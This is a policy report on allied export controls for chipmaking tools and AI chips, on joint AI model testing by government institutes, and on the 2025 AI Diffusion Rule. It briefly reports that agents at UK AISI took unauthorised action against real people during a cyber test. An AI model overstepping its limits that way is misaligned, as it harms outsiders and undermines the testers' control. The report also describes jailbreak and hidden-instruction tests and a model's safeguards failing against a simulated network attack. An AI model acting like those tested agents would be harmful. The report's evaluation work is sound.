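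| First eligible in 2024 | For every item in the table | For some items |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | Italy, United Kingdom | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain |
| 17 September | Finland | Denmark |
| 1 November | Norway | |
| 2 December | Netherlands | New Zealand, Slovenia |

To qualify, a country must have adopted "equivalent technical parameters" that "substantially align" with the American ones, and BIS decides whether it has. The test compares descriptions of goods, such as how precise a machine must be before it needs a licence, but not how often the government refuses licences or how well it catches smugglers. Under that wording, a country that copied the US specifications could qualify even if it approved every sale to China.

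Enforcement varies widely between allies. The United States gave BIS $222.4 million in fiscal year 2024, almost twice what Germany planned to give its export-control office in 2025. But a test based on technical descriptions is quick and fairly objective, and allies would probably resent an American audit of their licensing decisions.

The reward for matching the controls was also modest. BIS would presume approval of licence applications for a group of friendly countries that had not matched them, so the exception mainly saved these countries paperwork and waiting time. BIS weakened the incentive further with a general licence for existing joint work on gate-all-around transistors, which let US companies keep supplying technology to certain partners in allied countries if the work had begun by 6 September 2024. The eligible countries included South Korea and Taiwan, where the leading manufacturers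 of advanced chips are based. Neither country is in the table. The licence protected useful projects, but it also removed one of the better reasons for those two governments to adopt the controls.

### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, offered a larger benefit to fewer countries. From September 2024 the US State Department, which licenses arms exports, let approved companies and government bodies in the three countries trade most military goods and services without individual licences. Australian and British users have to enrol and pass government checks. Some technologies, including some for long-range missiles, are excluded and still need licences.

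BIS had already removed most of its licence requirements for Australia and the United Kingdom. Britain has a corresponding open general licence, which the government updated in October 2025. It covers military and dual-use goods moving between the three countries, according to Chaudfontaine Newsletter's *Issue 61* (2025).

The AUKUS exemption depends on a country's whole export-control system and on vetting individual users, while the BIS exception for Implemented Export Controls depends on whether the country's controls match US controls on each item and requires no list of approved buyers. An ally's coverage can therefore differ widely between the two. In December 2024 Australia had the AUKUS exemption for most weapons but did not qualify under the BIS exception for the 3D-printing equipment or for some of the quantum items.

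There is also a stronger case that AUKUS changed an ally's law. Congress first made the exemption conditional on Australia and Britain having controls comparable to those of the United States. Australia had to legislate to qualify, and in 2024 it passed a law that, among other things, restricted the transfer of controlled technology to foreign people inside Australia, much like the American rule on deemed exports. But the partners were already planning to share submarine technology, so Australia had far more at stake than faster licences.

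### Did the reward change anyone's controls?

The timing suggests that the BIS exception mostly recognised existing alignment. Eight of the 14 foreign countries qualified on the day it began. Germany had changed its list in July, and Japan gained eligibility for more items on 17 September, the month it added electron microscopes and gate-all-around technology to its own controls. Finland and Denmark qualified after 11 days, which is too little time to draft and adopt new controls in response to the exception.

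The United States and other countries also aligned their controls with each other's. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls* (2024) reported that the rule would bring US controls into line with restrictions that several countries had already announced or put in place. BIS said the controls came from long discussions with its partners. The public dates don't rule out that officials promised the exception during those talks, in which case it could have influenced countries before publication.

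The Netherlands is the country most likely to have changed its controls because of the exception. It announced the controls it lacked in October 2024 and qualified for every item in December. But it had already been extending its controls for more than a year and gave security reasons for doing so.

South Korea is a harder test because its government had held back on chip controls. A law passed in August 2024 removed the main legal obstacle by letting it adopt controls agreed outside the traditional international groups, but by March 2025 it had still not used the power for advanced chip technology. Faster licences for quantum computers are worth little compared with South Korea's chip sales to China, which came to about $66 billion in 2022, roughly 60 per cent of its chip exports. That figure includes sales to companies such as Apple that assemble products in China.

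The United States had made a similar offer in 2022 over Russia, excusing countries from certain US requirements if they committed to "substantially similar" controls on Russia and Belarus, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. Australia and Austria were on the list of exempt countries by 3 March, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion explains that speed much better than the exemption does.

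Rewards that follow alignment can still be useful, because they spare companies from applying for two licences for the same item and give a country something to lose if it later drops its controls. They are weaker evidence of alignment if the United States also gives them for promises. In July 2026, BIS gave the United Arab Emirates favoured status, citing its "commitment to implementing effective export controls" (BIS 2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* says the status "sits oddly" with the country's absence from the international control groups.

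### Pressure on allies that did not match

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over chipmaking equipment that foreign companies sell to China. BIS presumes that US tools helped make nearly every chip, so a foreign machine that contains even one chip may fall under the rule.

BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* lists 33 countries that are exempt from some of these requirements, including the Netherlands and Japan. BIS explained that the listed countries belonged to international control groups and had the legal authority to control the key equipment. A country did not need to have used that authority to be listed. Other countries can become exempt from some of the requirements by adopting equivalent controls.

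South Korea is not on the list. It belongs to all four main international groups and had arguably acquired the authority that August, so BIS's published reasons do not fully explain its absence. According to Allen and Goldston, US officials had decided that its controls were not equivalent. A South Korean company could therefore need an American licence for a sale that a Dutch company could make under Dutch law alone.

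Some members of Congress want to put the same pressure on the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment and servicing with US controls. According to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, the Commerce Department would have to extend US rules to allies' products if they could not show progress by then. Those rules would then cover the repair visit that Dutch law currently allows. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* calls the idea that Washington can align its allies' systems "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous".

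The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its objections grew sharper in the following weeks. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in the dispute, quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise" and reports that the EU's trade commissioner had also raised serious concerns. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

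## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes, 2023–2026

Allied governments can compare their chip controls by reading the technical limits in each other's lists. Models are harder to compare because their specifications do not show whether they could help someone break into a network or make a weapon, so someone has to test them. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to do this, and the institutes have run some of their tests together. Their main aim was to improve their methods, and licensing was barely a consideration. Even so, their joint work is the closest anyone has come to a shared assurance laboratory.

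### The institutes and their network

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), originally called the AI Safety Institute, grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its American counterpart, now called CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to UK AISI's blog, the two agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. They then evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and announced the results in November and December 2024.

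US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced an International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the AI summit in Seoul, according to NIST. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership doesn't match the chip supply chain very well, because Taiwan is not a member and the Netherlands has no seat of its own.

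In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator. The new name reflects a narrower focus on the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members compare methods and publish advice. Membership does not oblige a government to accept another member's results.

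The network has published three joint testing exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and United Kingdom; Australia and Japan repeated some tests | Singapore and United Kingdom; Australia, the EU, France and South Korea ran some tests or variations |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Two in each half of the exercise, unnamed |
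| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general questions | Harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, cybersecurity | AI agents handling fraud, private data and cybersecurity tasks |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |

### Why three laboratories got different scores

The November 2024 exercise was a trial run on easy public tests. All three institutes tested the same published model, so any large difference in scores had to come from how they ran the tests.

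Each institute tested the model on a set of school maths problems, giving it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4. The teams shared their code and output logs and found two causes of the difference (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They had allowed the model different lengths of reasoning, and their software extracted the final answer from its output in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, and the British score was 94.8.

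The gap on the reading test was harder to fix. The test included questions that the passage did not answer, to see whether the model would invent something. The Americans had the model reason first and spent extra time refining their instructions, and they scored it at 82.7. Singapore and Britain used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. Both approaches were valid, because the American score was closer to the model's best performance and the other two were closer to what a casual user might get. But if an export rule had required a licence for models scoring above 80, this model would have needed one under the American test and not under the other two.

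Testers of dangerous capabilities have to make choices such as which tools to give the model, how many attempts to allow and when to stop. Governments would therefore have to agree on these choices before they could share a threshold based on test results.

### More languages, then agents

The February 2025 exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. Members translated about 6,000 prompts, and Singapore ran them in all ten languages. A third model evaluated the answers, and people from the members' institutes then checked its evaluations in languages they knew.

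*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1 per cent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. The automated judge was less reliable than the testers needed, disagreeing with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15 per cent of Telugu answers, and more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. Often the judge accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful help. These figures come from one run per language, and most languages had few reviewers.

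Differences in local law also complicated the testing. Some prompts were requests for help infringing copyright, and Canada's reviewers noticed that one of the works, T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was out of copyright in Canada. A request that is harmful in one country can be lawful in another, so even a perfectly repeatable test may need a different pass mark in each country.

In the cybersecurity half of the exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large through two sets of tasks, one public and one French, and collected more than 130,000 responses. Members had agreed on the prompts beforehand and read the results in the same software, so they had much less to sort out than in November. Because one institute ran everything, there were no conflicting scores, but the exercise did not show whether separate laboratories would now agree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies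 for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against using the results to judge whether any system is unsafe or fit for release, which a licensing official would want to know.

In July 2025 the members moved on to testing agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of private information. Every tool was simulated, so an agent that agreed to send someone's money to a stranger moved no real money (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*). An agent passed a task by handling it safely, for example by refusing a malicious request, or by ignoring a harmful instruction hidden in a file while finishing the user's legitimate job.

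According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the agents passed only about 40 per cent of tasks in English, and the better agent's best result in any language was about 57 per cent. The highest scores in the earlier chat tests were around 99 per cent, but the models and tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The two automated judges disagreed with people about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, usually because they were too lenient, so a laboratory that relied on them would pass agents that a human reviewer would fail.

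Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests. They started from identical settings and then each changed a few. Making the output more random lowered one model's success rate but barely affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks the agents failed, and may have caused some of those failures.

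The finding about token limits did not hold for newer agents. By July 2026, UK AISI was reporting that higher limits changed these agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A limit that is ample for one year's models can be too low to show what the next year's models can do, so governments that fix their test conditions also need a way to revise them.

The United States, whose licences matter most, helped lead the 2024 exercise and contributed analysis to the cybersecurity work in February 2025. It is not listed among the participants in the July exercise, the network's largest.

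### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The United States kept working with Britain. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2, which is included in the table, had been the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks in June.

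| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Tasks reaching the most serious level of attack | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models had done so six or seven times in ten.

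The two institutes acknowledged limits to their tests. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in. Because of how Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of the tests on it, so its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have them on.

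The right comparison depends on what is being licensed, so a shared laboratory would have to test models both with and without their safeguards. Someone who holds a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, so a licence to export weights should depend on what the model can do without them. A foreign customer who only sends questions to the company's servers faces the safeguards every time, so an official deciding on that kind of access would want test results with the safeguards on.

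The assessment shows that two governments can agree on one set of numbers within a week, but this case was easier than most because neither had to reveal its own companies' secrets to the other. The institutes did not say who ran which test or whether each had repeated the other's work. They also had no power over Moonshot, which later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

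### Common methods and the UK–Canada renewal

On the day of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI also announced the network's first guide to good testing, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Five months earlier, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* had listed what members already agreed on, including clear aims, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. Members had not settled how much evaluators should disclose, or how to test a whole system rather than just the model inside it.

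The guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), covers existing tests that are marked automatically. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. An export official would need these parts most, and they are also the hardest to standardise. Members plan to work on agents next.

Britain and Canada went a little further in October 2026, when they renewed a partnership from 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices. They will also share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. But they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated testing, and neither government has undertaken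 to accept the other's assessment of a model.

### What a shared laboratory would need

A laboratory that tests a model after its release can warn people, as with Kimi K3, but is too late to advise on whether to export the model. Access before release currently depends on companies' goodwill. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreements with UK AISI, and that UK AISI's testers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI fixed before launch. Governments could make such access a condition of an export licence, which would give a laboratory much more leverage than the institutes have now.

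For many tests, the laboratory can send questions to a model on the company's own computers. Others require the model's weights, which the laboratory must then store. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to enlarge CAISI, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train the Llama model in the network's first exercise. Securing the weights would be harder. The Federation wants a site with no outside connection that could withstand an attack by a foreign state, and it cites researchers who believe no existing data centre or AI company is that secure.

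The testing site also has to contain the models. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents at UK AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October described security changes it had made and others it had not yet finished. A laboratory serving several governments would have to answer to all of them for the same kind of accident.

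Staff need security clearance because some tests draw on secrets, such as how nuclear weapons work. Clearance from one government doesn't automatically satisfy another. People with the right skills are also hard to keep. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, Chris Canal, who runs a testing company, describes British officials leaving for OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less.

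The partners would then have to agree on test conditions, including the model version, the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts and the scoring method. NAAIMES advises evaluators to score every model in the same way but allows them to tailor the prompts if they want to measure a model's best performance, as they usually would when testing for dangerous capabilities. The common rule might then have to specify how much effort each laboratory puts into drawing out that performance, since identical prompts could suit one model and handicap another.

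Governments would also need rules on who can see test materials and results. Canada's institute favours openness but would withhold test questions on weapons and hacking, along with successful ways around safeguards. Governments could share a short finding widely and restrict the questions and raw answers to a small group. Limiting that group to the Five Eyes would exclude six of the network's ten members, including Japan, South Korea and the EU.

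Finally, a test result goes out of date when the developer updates the model, as a Common Criteria certificate does when software is updated. It can also go out of date when someone gives an unchanged model better tools or more computing time. Full tests after every change would be slow. France's institute suggests that evaluators with few resources begin with light tests and go deeper only if they see warning signs. The same approach could work for updates, but a light test could miss a new ability it was not designed to find.

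### One facility, several laboratories or a lead evaluator

Governments could build and jointly staff a single testing facility. They would then have only one copy of each model to protect and no conflicting scores. But they would have to agree on a host, a budget and a director, and the host could later shut the others out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions two large shared projects, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. ITER is nine years behind schedule. A testing site would be far simpler to build, but AI developers release new models every few months and would not wait years for it.

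A network of accredited laboratories would let each government use its own cleared staff and start with the resources it already has. The November 2024 scores show, however, that laboratories can get different results from the same model. Accreditors could regularly send every laboratory the same model and suspend any whose results were far off. But if each laboratory needed the weights, thieves would have more places to steal them from, and the weights would be only as secure as the least secure laboratory.

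The cheapest option is to have one institute do the testing and the others accept its reports. CEPA's article argues for the British institute, which was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, a model the company had judged too dangerous to release. The institute published its findings within a week. It has tested more than 30 leading models and publishes its testing software. However, it cannot compel companies to cooperate, and most of them are American. Herbie Bradley, who helped set it up, doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. A government that cannot repeat a test must also trust the result, when its own access to a model may depend on it.

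For sensitive tests, a lead evaluator is the most realistic of the three options because it is closest to what Britain and the United States already do. It would be better for the two countries to check each other's work than to rely on one of them. An accredited network suits the automated tests in the NAAIMES guide, because their questions are less secret and laboratories can run them without the model's weights.

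### Staff and money

CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025, according to the Federation, which put this at roughly a tenth of UK AISI's budget. The Federation lists UK AISI's initial funding as £100 million (about $125 million), which isn't an annual figure, so the ratio is only approximate. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

The Federation's enlarged centre, "CAISI+", would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Those figures come from an advocate's memo and cover research and emergency response as well as testing, so a laboratory that only ran tests should cost less. They still allow a rough estimate of what sharing could save. Five allies that each built a centre at the lowest estimate would spend $775 million on setup and $335 million a year in total. If they shared one centre of the same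 size, each would pay about $31 million for setup and $13 million a year, although the centre might need to be bigger to handle five governments' requests.

CAISI has also had leadership problems. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. The article referred to the centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

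Congress could make CAISI more stable. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Until such a bill passes, an ally that accepted CAISI's results would be relying on a body that the White House can reorganise at will and whose recent work outsiders cannot read.

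### Secrets and company confidentiality

People who already have weapons knowledge are best placed to test a model for it, but their questions can reveal some of what they know. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work between rivals, such as the United States and China, can expose such secrets, improve a partner's own AI, or let the partner plant hidden weaknesses in shared software. The risks are smaller between allies that already share intelligence, but the United States now also tests models through a classified process, and allies may not see the results.

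A government could keep its test questions private and share only the scores with its partner. This protects the secrets in the questions and stops developers from training models on them. But the partner then cannot tell whether the questions were any good. As a compromise, a few security-cleared people from each government could inspect the questions without taking copies.

Companies worry that their weights or unreleased products will leak, and that rivals or regulators will see poor results. The network partly avoided these problems by testing models whose weights were already public and by not linking scores to names in its 2025 reports. Export officials cannot use anonymous scores, because they have to know which model they are licensing. The British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 are more encouraging, since both developers gave two governments access before release.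 Asking them to give ten governments access would be a much bigger request, which is another reason to have one or two institutes do the testing.

### Unequal partners

Members have not had equal roles in the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya translated, marked answers and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the July 2025 exercise, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, and Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that both countries may have chosen their roles.

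This affects the quality of the results as well as fairness. In July 2025 the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people who could spot the mistakes had the least say over the judges. It also affects trust, since a government that has only translated prompts has little basis for checking someone else's verdict.

Adan and colleagues propose that each participant lead at least one area of testing, have direct access to the model and be free to publish separately. This would help, but it conflicts with the case for limiting how many people can access the weights and dangerous questions. A workable division might give every participant direct access for ordinary tests and restrict weapons-related tests to cleared teams.

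The shortage of skills goes well beyond Kenya. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, looked at 24 countries and found most of them better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation. Many governments would therefore have no laboratory unless they shared one.

### When export rules restrict the testers

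Testing at a shared laboratory meant to support export controls could violate those controls. For example, an American company might ask a team to test whether its model gives dangerous advice about a controlled pathogen. If it does, and a British tester in San Francisco reads the advice, that may be a deemed export to Britain. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) point out in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that permission can take a month or more, while companies often want testing finished within weeks.

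Whether the team needs permission depends on the information and the tester's nationality. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) let exporters send many kinds of biological technology without a licence to members of the Australia Group, 43 governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons. Britain, Japan and South Korea are members, but Singapore and Kenya are not, so Singaporean and Kenyan testers might need a licence, or an exception for foreign agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence.

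The State Department's arms rules are stricter. They cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and a company needs approval to share controlled information about them with practically any foreigner. The exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover this information. A team could therefore discuss some of the model's answers freely but need a State Department licence to discuss others.

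Published information is generally exempt from export controls, but confidential test results are not published, and a model may combine public facts into something new. The EAR also forbid American testers to assist in making biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues think honest safety testing should not count as such assistance, but BIS has not clearly said so. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

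The rules also give companies a good reason to test models thoroughly before release, since a company whose public model gave controlled information to foreign users might be responsible for an illegal export. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to keep the controls and add a narrow exception for approved testing organisations that screen their staff, keep records and undergo audits. They would limit it to testers from low-risk countries.

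Governments can start a small laboratory without waiting for the exception. Both departments can already issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. Such an authorisation would be a pre-vetted licence for the testers, and the laboratory would have to update it whenever someone joined the team.

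## The AI Diffusion Rule and its pre-approved operators, January–May 2025

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user programme, which had covered only China and India, to data centres in other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for sending advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and made pre-approved operators a central part of the system. No government has written a more complete pre-vetted licensing system for AI. BIS abandoned the rule that May, two days before exporters had to comply.

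### The 2024 programme for data centres

In October 2023, BIS had already extended the US licence requirement for chips beyond China to other countries of concern, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Under the 2024 programme, a data-centre operator in one of these countries could apply for approval of particular sites. The approval covered any controlled dual-use item those sites needed, not just chips.

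In its application, the operator had to list its current and potential customers, describe its network and explain how much computing power each use would need (Federal Register, 2024). BIS then set conditions according to the risk, which could include keeping out anyone working for a company on the Entity List or limiting the computing power supplied to customers from countries of concern.

An operator couldn't know its exact conditions until BIS decided, which made a data centre hard to plan. The January 2025 rule set out standard conditions in advance.

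### Three groups of countries

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country but relaxed the requirement for some buyers. The terms depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering through a German subsidiary.

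| | Favoured allies | Middle group | Barred destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | In the EU: Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. Elsewhere: the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Everyone else | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia |
| Large chip orders | No licence for companies from this group or the United States | Licence within a national cap, or approval as an operator | BIS presumes refusal |

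Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the middle group at about 120 countries.

BIS said that countries on the favoured list had to have government measures against diversion and companies likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests. It did not publish an assessment of each country, and its choices did not follow the test it had introduced four months earlier for a licence exception covering quantum computers and chipmaking tools. BIS put Slovenia in the middle group, although Slovenia had matched some of those controls. It included South Korea and Taiwan among the 18 favoured countries, although neither had qualified for the exception. BIS may have given more weight to their importance in chip manufacturing than to their export laws.

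The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is based on operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,975 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 15,800. Each middle-group country could receive 790 million TPP under individual licences between 2025 and 2027. A January 2025 White House fact sheet put this at 50,000 advanced chips, or 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse further ones. BIS could as much as double a country's cap if its government gave Washington suitable security assurances.

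India and Iceland had the same cap. Because the cap was measured in total processing performance (TPP), it covered fewer chips as chips became more powerful. A country would have used up its whole allocation with 20,000 chips rated at 39,500 TPP each, two and a half times the rating behind the White House figure.

### Exceptions for allied companies and small orders

A company from a favoured country could buy chips for a data centre in any favoured country under a new licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization. A German company could equip a site in Frankfurt without a licence, while a Polish company building next door could not. The buyer had to sign a certificate once, promising three things:

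- not to rent out the chips for training the most advanced models to companies based or located outside the favoured group;
- not to pass the chips to such companies;
- not to send them to any user or use that US rules prohibit.

If the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 chips, the supplier also had to send the certificate to BIS. The White House told allies that "no restrictions" applied to these sales. Almost none applied to the purchase itself, but there were restrictions on what the buyer could do afterwards.

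The Low Processing Performance exception, for small orders, was open to all buyers except those in the barred destinations and companies based there. It allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 chips, which did not count against the national cap. The supplier had to ship directly to the buyer, obtain a statement that the buyer was within its limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 chips, the supplier had to notify BIS beforehand.

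The rule treated the ultimate parent as the buyer, so subsidiaries could not each claim a separate allowance. But the exception still depended on buyers honestly disclosing who owned them. Twelve shell companies with no visible connection could together have ordered 20,400 chips a year. BIS would have had the paperwork to look for such a pattern, but only after most of the chips had shipped.

### Universal and national operators

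A company that wanted more chips in the middle group could apply to become a validated end user. There were two kinds.

| | Universal operator | National operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies based in the United States or a favoured ally | Companies based anywhere except a barred destination |
| Where the approval applied | Worldwide, except barred destinations | One country, with a separate approval for each additional one |
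| Limit on computing power | No more than 25 per cent of the company's total outside the favoured group and the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country there | A fixed allowance for each company in each country |
| Extra limit for US companies | No more than 50 per cent outside the United States | None |

A universal operator could expand without asking for permission each time, but it had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre and 60 days before moving chips between countries. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days. It could not add requirements beyond the published guidelines when approving an application, but it could impose new conditions when an operator moved chips or entered another country.

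A national operator's allowance began at 633 million TPP in early 2025, equal to about 40,000 chips. It was set to rise to about 100,000 chips by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. These were cumulative limits on what the company installed in that country under the rule, and they were separate from the national cap. BIS set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

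National operators also depended more on diplomacy. Under the guidelines, a middle-group company was eligible only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could withdraw the company's status if either government ended the arrangement. Another part of the regulation provided only that officials "may" seek assurances from the host country, so applicants could not be sure how strict the requirement was.

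The percentages for universal operators limited computing power in allied countries as well as keeping chips away from China. An American company with 60 per cent of its computing power in Britain and Japan would have broken the 50 per cent limit even if it had no chips in a risky country. BIS argued that theft was possible even in an ally with strong export controls, and that keeping America's lead in AI was a matter of national security. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training leading models in the United States and closely allied countries.

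### What operators had to do

Both kinds of operator had to follow security guidelines based on FedRAMP High, the strictest US government standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response time. Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a barred country could have unescorted access. Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet these building, network and staffing requirements.

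Other duties concerned business with China. Operators had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in barred destinations, and disclose any joint ventures with such companies. They also had to follow US limits on investing in Chinese technology, even if they were not American. A Dutch operator would therefore have had to accept those limits to get its chips, even if Dutch law had no similar limits. In this way, the rule could have spread US restrictions through companies without allied parliaments having to pass new laws.

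Operators still had to report every six months, as under the 2024 programme, and include a count of the chips at each facility, including any lost or sold. They had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. Only national operators still had to give BIS their customer lists, and they also had to show how they could verify that chips had not left the country.

One method the rule suggested was to measure how long a signal takes to travel between the data centre and a secure server nearby. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the equipment is no more than 150 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since network congestion could also cause it.

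Operators could run finished models for customers anywhere outside the barred destinations. But they could not use a data centre in the middle group to train a model above the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, or rent computing power to a middle-group company for that purpose.

### A 20,000-chip data centre in Poland

Suppose a Japanese cloud company and a Polish one each want to install 20,000 chips in Poland, which was in the middle group. At 15,800 TPP per chip, each project comes to 316 million TPP.

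| Permission | Japanese company | Polish company |
|---|---|---|
| Exception for allied companies | No, because the site is in Poland | No |
| Exception for small orders | About 1,700 chips a year | About 1,700 chips a year |
| Universal operator | Yes, if it owns about 286,000 such chips in total | Not eligible |
| National operator | Yes, with approval for Poland | Yes, if Poland has an arrangement with the United States |
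| Individual licence | BIS presumes approval | BIS presumes approval until Poland reaches its cap |
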